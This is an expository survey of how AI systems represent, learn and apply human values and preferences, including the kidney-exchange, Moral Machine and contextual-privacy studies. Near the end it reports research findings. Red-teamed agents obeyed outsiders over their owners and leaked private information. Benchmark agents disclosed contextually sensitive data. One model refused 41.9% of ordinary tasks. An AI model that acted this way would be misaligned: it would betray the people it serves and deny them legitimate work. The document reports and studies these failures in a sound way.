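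The same group's *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* reports that following the ethical principles did not significantly lower the quality of decisions, as judged by the person's own preferences. This suggests that the person gives up little of what they prefer, but it is not evidence that the ethical network was right. Rossi and Mattei do not settle who should write that network.

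### Comparing one person's scores with another's

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities describe one person at a time. Doubling all the patient's scores changes none of his choices, even among gambles, so 20, 12, 4 and 0 describe him as well as 10, 6, 2 and 0. But doubling them does change the robot's choice, because the robot adds his scores to other people's. Telling the daughter had the highest total with the original scores. If the patient's scores are doubled, the reminder has the highest total, 22, and if they are tripled, waiting does, with 31.

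Maximin has the same weakness. Tripling the patient's scores raises the worst score for telling the daughter from 2 to 6. The worst score for a reminder stays at 5, because it comes from the daughter and the care provider. The robot therefore tells the daughter, which the patient ranks third. Under the other rule, the same change makes the robot do what he most wants.

The usual remedy is to give everyone the same scale, as the 0 to 10 table did. This stops anyone from gaining influence by using bigger numbers. But a patient who is terrified of strangers in his flat and a patient who finds them tiresome may both give the nurse a 0, and the robot will treat their objections as equally strong.

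Some theorists interpret utility as an amount of welfare, which one could in principle compare between people. On this view, the terrified patient's 0 should count for more, though someone would have to measure his terror. Others think utility only represents one person's ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this dispute goes back to the 1950s.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues allow a narrower comparison. If two people share a grounding, a designer can meaningfully say that one gives privacy more weight relative to safety than the other does. This compares their priorities, but not how much each would suffer from a phone call. A designer can avoid the problem by collecting only rankings, but rankings don't record how strongly anyone feels.

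### Values without a common scale

A single person may also be unable to compare two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without thinking them equally good. They call this a *preferential gap*. One sign of such a gap is that a small bonus doesn't decide her choice, whereas if the options were exactly equal, an extra hundred dollars for moving should make her move.

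A single utility number can't represent this kind of gap, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that real people do have such gaps, so they recommend formats that can leave some pairs of options unranked. One is the CP-net. Another is a list of scores, one per value, where one option beats another only if it scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one. By that standard, neither of the driver's two routes beats the other. A third format gives each option a range instead of a number and treats options with overlapping ranges as undecided.

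A gap in the recorded preferences is useful if it prompts the robot to ask. But the gap may come from the format, as with the one pair of options that the patient's CP-net left unranked, so the robot can't assume that he is undecided. When there is no time to ask, the robot needs another way to choose.

By contrast, Bontempi argues in *Ethics2vec* (2025) that accepting a machine's decisions commits people to relative weights for its possible errors. Suppose a car brakes only when it puts the chance of a pedestrian ahead at more than 1%. That policy makes sense if failing to brake for a person is 99 times as bad as braking for an empty bag. A passenger who endorses the policy has implicitly accepted that ratio, even if she says that nobody can put a price on a life. In a simulation with 20 artificial agents, Bontempi recovered such ratios from the agents' errors.

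The argument works only if using the car means endorsing how it drives. A passenger may have no other car, or may not know its threshold. His method does seem useful for showing people the trade-offs a machine already makes, so that they can object.

### Preferences, reasons and needs

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more fundamentally to every format that records only which options a person prefers, because it leaves out the person's reasons. Suppose two patients refuse the same pill and rank the robot's four options identically. One refuses because the pill makes him dizzy, and the other because he believes he has already taken it. The first might welcome a call to the doctor about a different drug, while the second needs to see the empty compartment in his pillbox. A robot that stores only their rankings can't tell the two patients apart, and it has no basis for predicting what either would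 think of an option not on the list.

They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as health or honesty, weighs these against each other where possible, and then decides. This resembles a value system with a grounding and weights, but the second stage may leave options unranked and may record the justification for a trade-off. They also doubt that simple measurements can capture most values. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, one has to work out what the other person is trying to do.

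Their alternative is to align a system with standards that suit its social role and that the stakeholders negotiate. A care robot would then follow agreed standards of good care and treat the patient's wishes as one consideration among several. This lets the robot consider his need for the medicine, but it also risks paternalism, since other people would help decide when his refusal counts. Stakeholders would presumably negotiate according to their own preferences, so the system still needs some record of preferences, though perhaps only at the design stage.

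Most alignment research treats preferences as sufficient to represent values, according to Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They read 94 papers and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 79% neither defined nor described values. The sample probably overstates how common this is, because it consists of papers citing four influential works. At least three of those works are about training models on human feedback, which usually takes the form of preferences. The readers also had only 75% agreement on whether a paper defined values.

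Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that utilities and rankings are still convenient because they are compact, and accept learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. A designer can represent needs alongside preferences. The Andersons' medication robot stored the possible harm from a missed dose separately from the patient's refusal, so it could register that he needed the pill without recording that he wanted it.

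## Learning preferences from people's answers and behaviour

After choosing a format for representing preferences, a designer still has to fill it with the preferences of actual people. Most people can say which of two patients they would save, but few could say how many years of life should count as much as having one dependent child. Many researchers therefore ask people to choose between two options at a time, then use a program to infer scores or weights from the answers. Others start from experts' judgments about particular cases, or from people's behaviour.

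### Scores from paired comparisons

The standard tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option *i* a positive score *pᵢ* and predicts how often people will choose it over another option *j*:

*P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)*

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) give an example with three patients who each need a kidney. Suppose 100 people compare each pair. They choose patient *a* over *b* 63 times, *a* over *c* 72 times and *b* over *c* 58 times. If the program sets *a*'s score at 1, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for *b* and 0.40 for *c*. These scores predict 64, 71 and 59 choices. The predictions are slightly off because two adjustable scores can't match all three percentages. Only the ratios between scores matter, so doubling all of them doesn't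 change the predictions.

Patient *a*'s score is 2.5 times *c*'s, which means that people choose *a* about 2.5 times for every time they choose *c*, not that they think *a*'s life is worth 2.5 times as much. The scores also don't show how certain each person is. If each person answers once, a split of 63 to 37 could come from 100 people who can hardly decide or from two groups who are each certain.

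A second version of the model gives weights to features instead of scores to whole options. The program multiplies each difference between two patients by the weight for that feature, adds up the results to get a total *D*, and predicts that the person will choose the first patient with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−D)). Suppose someone's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each dependent child. Patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, but B has one more child. *D* is then 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the predicted chance of choosing A is 62%.

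The ratio of the weights shows that this person values one child as much as five years of life. The overall size of the weights shows how consistently they follow that rule. If someone followed it without exception, their weights would grow without limit, even if their preference were mild.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that Iyad Rahwan's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. Visitors see a self-driving car that is about to kill someone, and decide whether it should stay on course or swerve and kill someone else. Each session has 13 dilemmas, with two testing each of six characteristics of the potential victims (gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number) and one chosen at random.

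"The Moral Machine experiment" (Awad et al., 2018) collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Participants tended to save people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Those in a cluster of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries favoured the young less than participants elsewhere. Those in a Latin American and French-influenced cluster had a stronger preference for women, the fit and people of high status. The preference for high status was also stronger in countries with more economic inequality.

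A car maker could in principle turn these results into weights, but there are good reasons not to. For example, the last finding, that people in unequal societies save executives over homeless people, is informative about those societies but is hardly a reason for a car to do the same. The site also had no question about whether status should count, so visitors who thought a car should ignore it could express this only by choosing at random.

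The participants chose to visit the site, and their answers had no consequences for them. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, warn that pooling answers can dilute minority opinions when a population is varied enough, and the differences between countries suggest that this one is. The dilemmas are also unrealistic, since a real car would rarely know a pedestrian's profession or be certain who would die. These objections seem to rule out using the results as instructions, but they matter less if a designer only wants to know which policies would cause outrage, and where.

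### The kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues tried to avoid one of these problems by first asking people which features should count. They told 100 people about the waiting list for kidneys and asked each to name four features of patients that a policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as a feature to consider and 10 times as one to ignore, though the question had mentioned age as an example. The counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. Dependants came fourth, with only 18 in favour, so the researchers kept the first three.

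They then gave each feature two values, which made eight imaginary patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people judged every pair, a total of 8,092 choices. Fitting a Bradley-Terry score to each patient gave these results:

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
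| 30 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

Freedman and colleagues put the scores into a program for running a kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. The program first finds the largest number of transplants it can arrange. If several arrangements reach that number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. The researchers used the scores only to break ties because nobody in the survey had chosen between, say, one patient at the top of the table and two at the bottom.

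They compared this program with the standard one, which breaks ties arbitrarily, in 20 simulations of five years each. Both programs matched about 62% of patients overall. The standard program matched every type of patient at about that rate, while the new one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the change affected pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as those in which the patient has type O.

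The exact scores mattered very little. When the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the program matched each type at nearly the same rate. This makes errors in the scores less worrying, as long as the program uses them only to break ties. If it could give up two transplants to secure one with a higher score, the gap between 1 and 0.236 would matter a great deal.

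The study shows that the process can work from survey to allocation, but not that the resulting priorities are right. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights. They recruited respondents from an online work platform, and say that a real exchange should also involve patients, donors and medical staff. A real policy would also need to distinguish more than two ages.

### Answers that change

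All of this assumes that people would give the same answers if asked again later. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by asking people similar questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which were repeated in every session with the patients and their features in a different order. The researchers recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and analysed only those who answered at least half of the questions (19 and 52 people).

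When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals almost never changed their minds. On the three controversial pairs in the second study, people went against their own more frequent choice 12% to 14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six repeated pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair. They also changed their answers more often when their own fitted weights put the two patients close together. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this, because it gives options with similar scores a nearly equal chance of being chosen. Some inconsistency is therefore compatible with a stable set of weights, or with not minding which patient gets the kidney. A program also learns most about someone's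 weights from close calls, where their answers are least reliable.

To find out whether the weights changed, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and used the models to predict choices for every possible pair. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on about 73%. Models of a simulated person who always followed the same rule agreed on only 89%, because each model learned from few answers. The method therefore explains some of the disagreement, but one person's preferences on different days still seem only slightly more alike than those of two different people.

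A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. They changed their answers to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The error rate in predicting people's choices was 5–16% higher for the least stable participants than for stable ones, and it grew over time for the unstable participants.

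The researchers also found that some people considered fewer features as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. A program should presumably ignore variation that comes from tiredness and follow changes that come from reflection, but choices alone aren't enough to distinguish them. Someone who stops considering a patient's drinking may have decided that it's unfair to consider it, or may just want to finish the survey. Asking the same questions again reveals that answers change, and asking for reasons might help to explain why.

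### How people reason about kidneys

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who explained which features of a patient should matter and then talked through their reasoning on three choices between patients. Ten used thresholds or treated a feature in some other way that a simple weight can't express. One participant cared whether a patient had any dependants but not whether there were one or two, because losing a parent is terrible either way. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, when they thought staying on dialysis became seriously dangerous.

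Features also affected each other. For example, two participants thought dependants mattered only if they were young. A model that adds up fixed weights has to give a second child the same weight as the first, and a grown-up child the same weight as a baby. Many earlier studies use such models, including work that trains them on Moral Machine answers to predict people's judgments and vote on new dilemmas. A designer could add thresholds and combinations by hand, but these would differ from person to person.

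Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion while explaining it, and six expressed uncertainty about their decisions. One participant first said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, but then started using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. This looks more like learning than error, and suggests that some people form their preferences while answering.

The interviews also support the objection that choices leave out reasons. Some participants held heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because the patient had brought the illness on himself. A model fitted to their choices might give drinking the same weight for both groups. But if the patient had since stopped drinking, the first group would have less reason to object, while the second might object as much as before.

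Twenty interviews can't show how common each way of reasoning is, and people's explanations may not match what drives their choices. A model can also predict people's answers well without reasoning as they do. Boerstler and colleagues used a random forest, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, to predict individual participants' answers with about 90% accuracy. Such a model is hard to inspect, so a patient denied a kidney because of its prediction would struggle to find out why. Thirteen of the 20 interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with a lot of human oversight.

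### A principle from ethicists' cases

The Andersons, who built the medication robot, ask ethicists instead of the public. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that derives a principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. For each case, an ethicist says which of two actions is better and scores how far each one satisfies or violates every relevant duty. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's.

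One example is a car that can take control from its driver. The first two cases involve three duties: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy.

- The driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the new lane is clear. The car should leave her in control. The differences are (0, 0, 2), because the actions differ only on autonomy.
- The driver keeps drifting out of her lane, with nothing ahead. The car should take over. The differences are (0, 2, −2), a gain in lane-keeping and a loss of autonomy.

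The program starts with a principle under which every action is preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the wrong action is no longer preferable in either case. If this also excludes a correct verdict, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. After these two cases, one action is preferable to another if it is at least 1 better on lane-keeping, or if it is no more than 1 worse on lane-keeping and no more than 1 worse on autonomy.

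In a third case, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. The ethicist would leave the driver alone, and the principle already gives that answer. In a fourth, the driver is braking for a bale of hay, and a vehicle close behind will hit her if she brakes suddenly. The car should take over, which requires a new clause, so the program adds that scoring at least 1 higher on preventing collisions is enough alone to make an action preferable.

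A principle that fits all its cases can still fail on a new one. Suppose one manoeuvre is slightly better than another at preventing a collision but far worse at protecting people from harm, and they are otherwise equal. After four cases, each manoeuvre is preferable to the other, the first under the new clause and the second under an older one. Ethicists would have to supply another case to resolve this. The program also detects when ethicists have given opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores. They then have to identify a further duty or score the existing ones more finely.

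The Andersons call a machine that acts on such a principle a *value-driven agent*. In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) explain how their eldercare robot uses its principle. The robot represents its situation as ten true-or-false facts, such as whether it is time for a reminder and whether the patient has refused his medicine. A decision tree learned from an ethicist's examples converts these facts into scores for each of six actions on seven duties. The robot then ranks the actions using the principle and performs the top one.

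This requires far less data than a survey, and the robot's designers can trace each decision back to the cases behind it. In the Andersons' test, ethicists agreed with the system's judgments on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. That is good evidence that the principle captures what ethicists think, but it doesn't show that patients would agree.

### Learning values from comparisons and behaviour

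Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues separate what a value means from how much weight a person gives it. They propose a method that learns both in two stages, using different data for each stage.

The first stage learns the meaning, or grounding, of each value. Experts compare two courses of action on a single value and say how much better one is, as a number *y* between 0 and 1. The program treats *y* as the output of a Bradley-Terry formula, which usually gives the probability of a choice, but here *y* represents the size of a difference. In the earlier example of a driver's two routes, the city scored −1.8 on efficiency and the highway −2.1. An expert comparing city with highway should therefore give 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 0.57. On sustainability, where the city did much worse, the answer should be about 0.31. A neural network then learns a scoring function that reproduces these answers.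 The experts give degrees because the next stage has to weigh a gain in time against a loss in fuel, and a plain "better" or "worse" would fix only the order of the routes.

The second stage learns a person's weights by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would explain the person's behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the behaviour that earns the most of it. The program starts with a trial set of weights, calculates how someone with those weights would act, and compares this with what the person did. It then adjusts the weights until the two match.

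Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (good and safe practice) against proximity (saving as many people as possible despite the danger). After 10,000 graded comparisons, the program recovered the weights that six simulated firefighters gave these values to within about 0.002, and predicted with more than 99% accuracy which of two courses of action they would prefer.

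The second simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, with drivers who cared to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program predicted their preferences at least 95% of the time, but it got some of the weights wrong. For example, it gave sustainability a weight of 0.15 for a simulated driver who gave it none. Fast roads in the simulation also tended to save fuel, so different weights led to the same routes. Such an error is harmless on these roads, but if a new road were fast and wasted fuel, a car using the wrong weights could avoid it when the driver would have taken it.

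The drivers and firefighters in both tests were simulated, not real people. They followed the same kind of weighted sum that the program was designed to find, and the program worked from their complete decision rules instead of a limited record of their behaviour. The program also assumes that people act on their values and consider other motives only to break ties. Baum's environmentalist who drives fast would violate this assumption, and the program would assign little weight to her concern for the environment.

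The amount of data needed is another obstacle. An expert making 60 comparisons a day, the rate in Boerstler and colleagues' sessions, would need more than five months to make 10,000. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could rate each course of action on a simple scale, and the program could calculate the comparisons from the ratings. They have tried a related method, which needs only judgements of "better" or "worse", on real data about single decisions, but they haven't yet tested either method on real people's sequences of actions.

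## Describing the social situation

A robot that has learned someone's preferences still has to determine which ones apply at a given moment. For example, its camera may detect two people at a table with plates in front of them. Before it mentions the evening medicine, the robot also needs to identify one of them as a guest, recognize that they are having dinner together, and take into account the patient's request not to discuss his health in company.

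Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and Singh (2023), in *Ethics in Multiagent Systems*, divide what such an agent must store into three models. The world model holds the context and the available actions, the social model holds norms and people's reactions to conduct, and the stakeholder model holds goals and values. In their version of the phone that decides how to ring, which value comes first depends on how the caller is related to the user, what the user's neighbour is doing and how noisy the place is. For one combination of caller and neighbour, the phone ranks the welfare of others (being reachable) above ambition (working undisturbed).

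The phone gathers information partly through an audio recorder, so finding out about a situation can itself intrude on someone. For example, if the phone uses the recorder to check whether the neighbour is busy, it records her without her permission.

### Norms with conditions

Ajmeri and colleagues write a norm as *type(subject, object, antecedent, consequent)*. The subject is the party that the norm binds or permits to do something, and the object is the party to whom the subject answers. The antecedent is the condition under which the norm applies, and the consequent is what the subject must, must not or may do. Here are two of their examples in this form:

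- commitment(meeting attendee, other attendees, during the meeting, keep phone on silent)
- prohibition(library visitor, library, in the silent reading area, answer a phone call)

A third type, the authorization, gives permission. A library might authorize its staff to make personal calls during lunch.

Social context enters through the antecedent. Suppose the care provider has promised to remind the patient when a dose is due, and the patient has forbidden any mention of his medicine in front of guests. The robot acts for the provider, so it stores two norms:

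- commitment(care provider, patient, dose due, remind him)
- prohibition(care provider, patient, guest present, mention his medicine aloud)

If someone walks in as a robot is about to give a medication reminder, what the robot should do depends on who that person is.

| Who enters | Norms that apply | Whose preferences are added | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Commitment | Nobody's | Remind him aloud |
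| A neighbour | Both | The neighbour's | Send the reminder to his phone |
| The nurse | Commitment | The nurse's | Remind him aloud or leave it to her |
| His daughter | Depends on whether he counts her as a guest | Nobody's, since she already had a row | Send the reminder to his phone, to be safe |

The robot has to identify the person, her relationship to the patient, and what he meant by "guest", because a sensor that only counted people would treat all three arrivals alike. It also has to add the neighbour to its list of stakeholders when she arrives and remove her when she leaves, since she might not want an alarm going off beside her.

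The robot can follow both norms as long as it has a silent way to remind him. If his phone is in another room and the dose can't wait, the robot must break one of them, and the norms don't determine which.

### Sanctions as feedback

A *sanction* is a positive or negative reaction to something an agent has done, such as a fine, a word of thanks, or the angry look that might make a phone quieter next time. For each decision, Ajmeri and colleagues have the agent identify its stakeholders, find out their value preferences, rank its options, act, and finally receive a sanction.

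To learn from a sanction, the agent has to work out what prompted it. If the neighbour frowns when the phone rings, she may object to the volume, the tune or the user answering. Or the noise may bother her only because she is on a call. A phone with no record that she was on a call would learn to stay silent whenever she is near.

Poros, one of the designs Ajmeri and colleagues describe, lets an agent reveal its context along with its action. The phone could ring loudly and send the neighbour's phone a message that the call is from a hospital. The neighbour (or her own agent) can then consider the reason for the ring, and may decide not to object. However, she also learns that the user is getting calls from a hospital, which he may have wanted to keep private.

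People can only sanction what they notice. If Frank's phone shares his location while he is visiting his aunt Hope, she may never find out, and her silence would look like approval. Sanctions also come after the act, which is acceptable when a phone rings loudly but less so when it leaks a diagnosis.

### Finding the values that matter in a context

Before a system can rank values in a context, somebody has to decide which values apply. There are general lists, such as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten values, which include security, tradition and self-direction. But people choosing an energy policy may find it easier to rank energy independence against an unspoiled landscape than to rank security against self-direction.

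Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021), in *Axies*, propose a method for finding such specific values. It starts from a large collection of opinions that people have written about the topic, and has two phases:

1. **Exploration.** Each member of a small group reads opinions alone. For each one, they name the value behind it and add some keywords, or move on if it suggests nothing new. A program picks the next opinion to be as different as possible from those the group has already read, so that nobody has to read them all. Readers stop when new opinions no longer change their lists.
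2. **Consolidation.** The group merges its lists. The program presents the two most similar values first, and the group combines them, rewords them or leaves them alone. Finally, the group writes down what holding each value means in this context.

In the test, each of two groups of three people made two lists of values, one from Dutch opinions on relaxing Covid-19 measures and one from opinions on a municipality's energy policy. Although the Covid collection had almost 60,000 opinions, each person's exploration took little more than an hour on average, and each consolidation took about two hours. Two policy experts and 52 online workers then assessed the lists. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the values were specific to their context, understandable, and consistent between groups. For example, one group's "economic prosperity" corresponded to the other's "economic security".

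The same team later asked online workers to label opinions with either these values or Schwartz's. The workers agreed with each other more often when they used the specific values, which is decent evidence that specific values are easier to apply. But agreement was low with both, so even with a good list, people often disagree about which value an opinion expresses.

Axies identifies which values to ask about, but a designer must still find out how each person ranks them. People must also choose the context, such as "Covid-19 measures", and decide whose opinions to collect. A list of values for care robots drawn from nurses' opinions could easily miss something that matters to patients, such as not being watched while eating. The robot also has to act in contexts much narrower than "home care", such as "a guest is at the table".

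### Privacy as a matter of context

Researchers have worked out the role of context most fully for privacy. In 2004 Helen Nissenbaum introduced *contextual integrity*, the view that privacy means information flowing in ways that suit the context. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five parameters the theory uses to describe each flow: the sender, the recipient, the data subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the *transmission principle* (the condition under which the information flows). A flow respects contextual integrity only if all five fit the norms of the context.

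Suppose the nurse tells the doctor that the patient has missed a dose. The nurse is the sender, the doctor is the recipient, the patient is the data subject and the missed dose is the information. The transmission principle is that she tells him in confidence and for the sake of the patient's treatment. This flow follows the norms. If she tells the neighbour instead, only the recipient has changed, but the flow breaks the norms. It also breaks them if she tells the doctor as a funny story for his next talk, which changes only the transmission principle. A robot that could only label missed doses "private" or "shareable" would either withhold the news from the doctor or might tell the neighbour.

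A description that separates the data subject from the sender and recipient can also include people who take no part in the exchange, such as Hope when Frank shares his location. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how language models handle *interdependent* information, which concerns several people at once.

*Privacy Conductor* also describes how Barth and colleagues turned the theory into a formal system. They wrote norms from legislation in linear temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events, such as a rule that consent must come before disclosure. Their system takes the norms as input, so someone has to supply them. Later researchers have used short invented scenarios to ask people which flows they find appropriate. This measures what a population accepts, but a particular patient may be stricter.

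The theory also seems to depend on existing norms being good. If care providers had always passed patients' records to insurers, the practice might fit the norms of home care but still wrong the patients.

### Loyalty and fairness in language models

Language models might make much of this formal description unnecessary, since they have learned from many accounts of social life. Recent studies have tested how well they interpret social situations and whether they act on those interpretations.

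*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used a dilemma in which someone witnesses a crime and knows who committed it. The researchers varied how serious the crime was, in four steps, and how close the culprit was to the witness (a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative). Each prompt asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or "Do you report it?" With three types of crime and several wordings, this made 1,296 prompts, which the researchers gave to six models.

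The models favoured reporting more than 90% of the time on average when asked what is right, and also chose it more than 90% of the time when asked what they would do themselves. They predicted reporting only about half the time when asked what people do, and less often for friends and family. Their explanations also changed with the question. In a case where a best friend is burgling a house, o3-mini answered that reporting him is right, mentioning justice and the risk of harm, but predicted that people wouldn't report him because of loyalty.

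The models therefore connected closeness with loyalty but gave loyalty little weight in their own decisions. This matters for a care robot, because a patient who confides in it may expect some loyalty. Giving loyalty little weight isn't obviously a fault, though. People protect their friends, but that doesn't show that they should, and many would want a machine to report a serious assault whoever committed it. The paper makes the more modest claim that giving loyalty so little weight is culturally selective, since some moral traditions treat duties to relatives as central.

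The wording of the prompts may also explain part of the result. The culprit is described as "their best friend", meaning the witness's best friend, but the last question asks what "you" would do. A model could reasonably answer as an outsider who has no friend to protect.

The evidence that the models predicted people correctly is weak. Four annotators judged 80 of the scenarios, and the models' predictions correlated strongly with their answers. But the annotators said whether each crime *should* be reported, which is different from whether people report it. The models were also fairly small or old by late 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

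### Agents that have an owner

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied language-model agents in a setting closer to real use. Each agent had its own email account, persistent memory, access to a chat server, and an owner who set it up and controlled it. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents, some as owners and some as outsiders, and many tried to make them fail.

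The agents often handled complex tasks well but kept poor track of their duties to different people. Some followed instructions from outsiders that did nothing for the owner, and some disclosed sensitive information. They also misjudged who could read which channel and posted in public what they had meant to keep private. Shapira and colleagues trace these failures partly to the lack of a *stakeholder model*, a coherent record of whom the agent serves, whom it deals with, whom its actions may affect and what it owes to each. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully.

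The agents' instructions named the owner, but a language model receives instructions and other text in the same stream and has no reliable way to check who wrote what. A table of stakeholders would therefore help only if the agent could also identify which of them was speaking.

The researchers set out to find such failures, so the study shows that they happen but not how often. The agents also resisted several attempts at manipulation.

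### Tests of contextual privacy

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how often agents break the norms of a context while doing ordinary office and household tasks. In each, the agent can read more information than it should share, but can finish the task without revealing anything inappropriate.

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios. In one, a user asked the agent to send a colleague, Nora, the remaining items on a to-do list, and it sent her all twelve, including those about the vet and the plumber. On average, agents leaked something inappropriate in 67.9% of scenarios. Skill at the task didn't prevent leaks, since Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information most often (in 96.6% of scenarios) and also leaked most often (in 98.3%). Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and GPT-5.4 in 18.8%, though GPT-5.4's rate was low partly because it refused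 41.9% of the tasks.

The problem seems to persist in newer models. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks, but the share of tasks in which they leaked protected information ranged from 32.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The software around the model also affected how often agents leaked information, since Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in a different framework.

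On average, agents leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7% of the time. They seem much better at recognising information that is sensitive nearly everywhere than information that is sensitive only in front of certain people, which is the kind contextual integrity is mainly about.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that made other agents leak, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. The results are more useful for comparing agents with one another.

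The third benchmark, *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026), tests agents on 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of people who may know it. Six models avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of single tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. An assistant that works all day has to avoid leaks in every task, so a small error rate adds up quickly.

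Agents leak information much less often when they reason explicitly about the recipient. Goel and Gurevych told three models to name the recipient and the norms that apply to that person before writing anything. On the tasks the models attempted, the leak rate fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the models included the required information more often. By contrast, when Staab and colleagues simply told agents to preserve the user's privacy, the share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for one model that share fell.

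Staab and colleagues then had the agents follow a longer procedure before acting. The agent records where each piece of information came from and why, estimates what the recipient already knows, and works out what they could infer. For example, a hospital that is owed money could find out what a vague phrase like "medical hardship" refers to by looking up the patient's file. The procedure cut the steps that leaked information by 53% to 80%. It also made the agents worse at their tasks, slightly for Gemini 3.8 Flash and considerably for DeepSeek V3.2, whose average task score fell from 0.90 to 0.72.

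All three benchmarks rely on language models to generate the scenarios and help judge the results, with some human checks. A low score therefore means that an agent departed from norms that a model wrote and researchers found plausible. Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that cultures, organisations and individual users may have different norms.

### The problem of relevance

The designers of a benchmark know which facts matter, because they put them there. The designer of a working system has to guess. Ajmeri and colleagues give an example from a hospital, whose first draft of a privacy norm reads:

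prohibition(physician, hospital, true, share patient's information with outside physicians)

"True" means that the norm always applies. If an unconscious patient arrives and only her doctor in another town knows which drugs she is allergic to, the norm forbids a conversation that could save her life. The second draft replaces "true" with "not an emergency", and this one added fact changes the right choice from avoiding the conversation to having it.

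The new draft also has gaps. Suppose the outside physician is the patient's violent former husband, and she has moved to get away from him. Telling him where she is could put her in danger, even in an emergency. A designer could add a condition for this too, but it's hard to see how they could list every such exception.

The care robot can make the same kind of mistake. In its table, waiting had the lowest total. But suppose the doctor stopped the prescription that morning and nobody updated the robot. Then the patient is right to refuse, and the robot should wait. The daughter and the care provider scored waiting low because they assumed he needed the pill. Better scores or a fairer aggregation rule wouldn't have helped, because the robot was missing a fact about the situation.

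Recording everything is unrealistic. It would mean constant surveillance of the patient and his visitors, and the robot would still have to pick out the few relevant facts from thousands. A fact can also become relevant unexpectedly, as the colour of a pill does when the pharmacy switches to a brand that looks like the patient's sleeping tablets.

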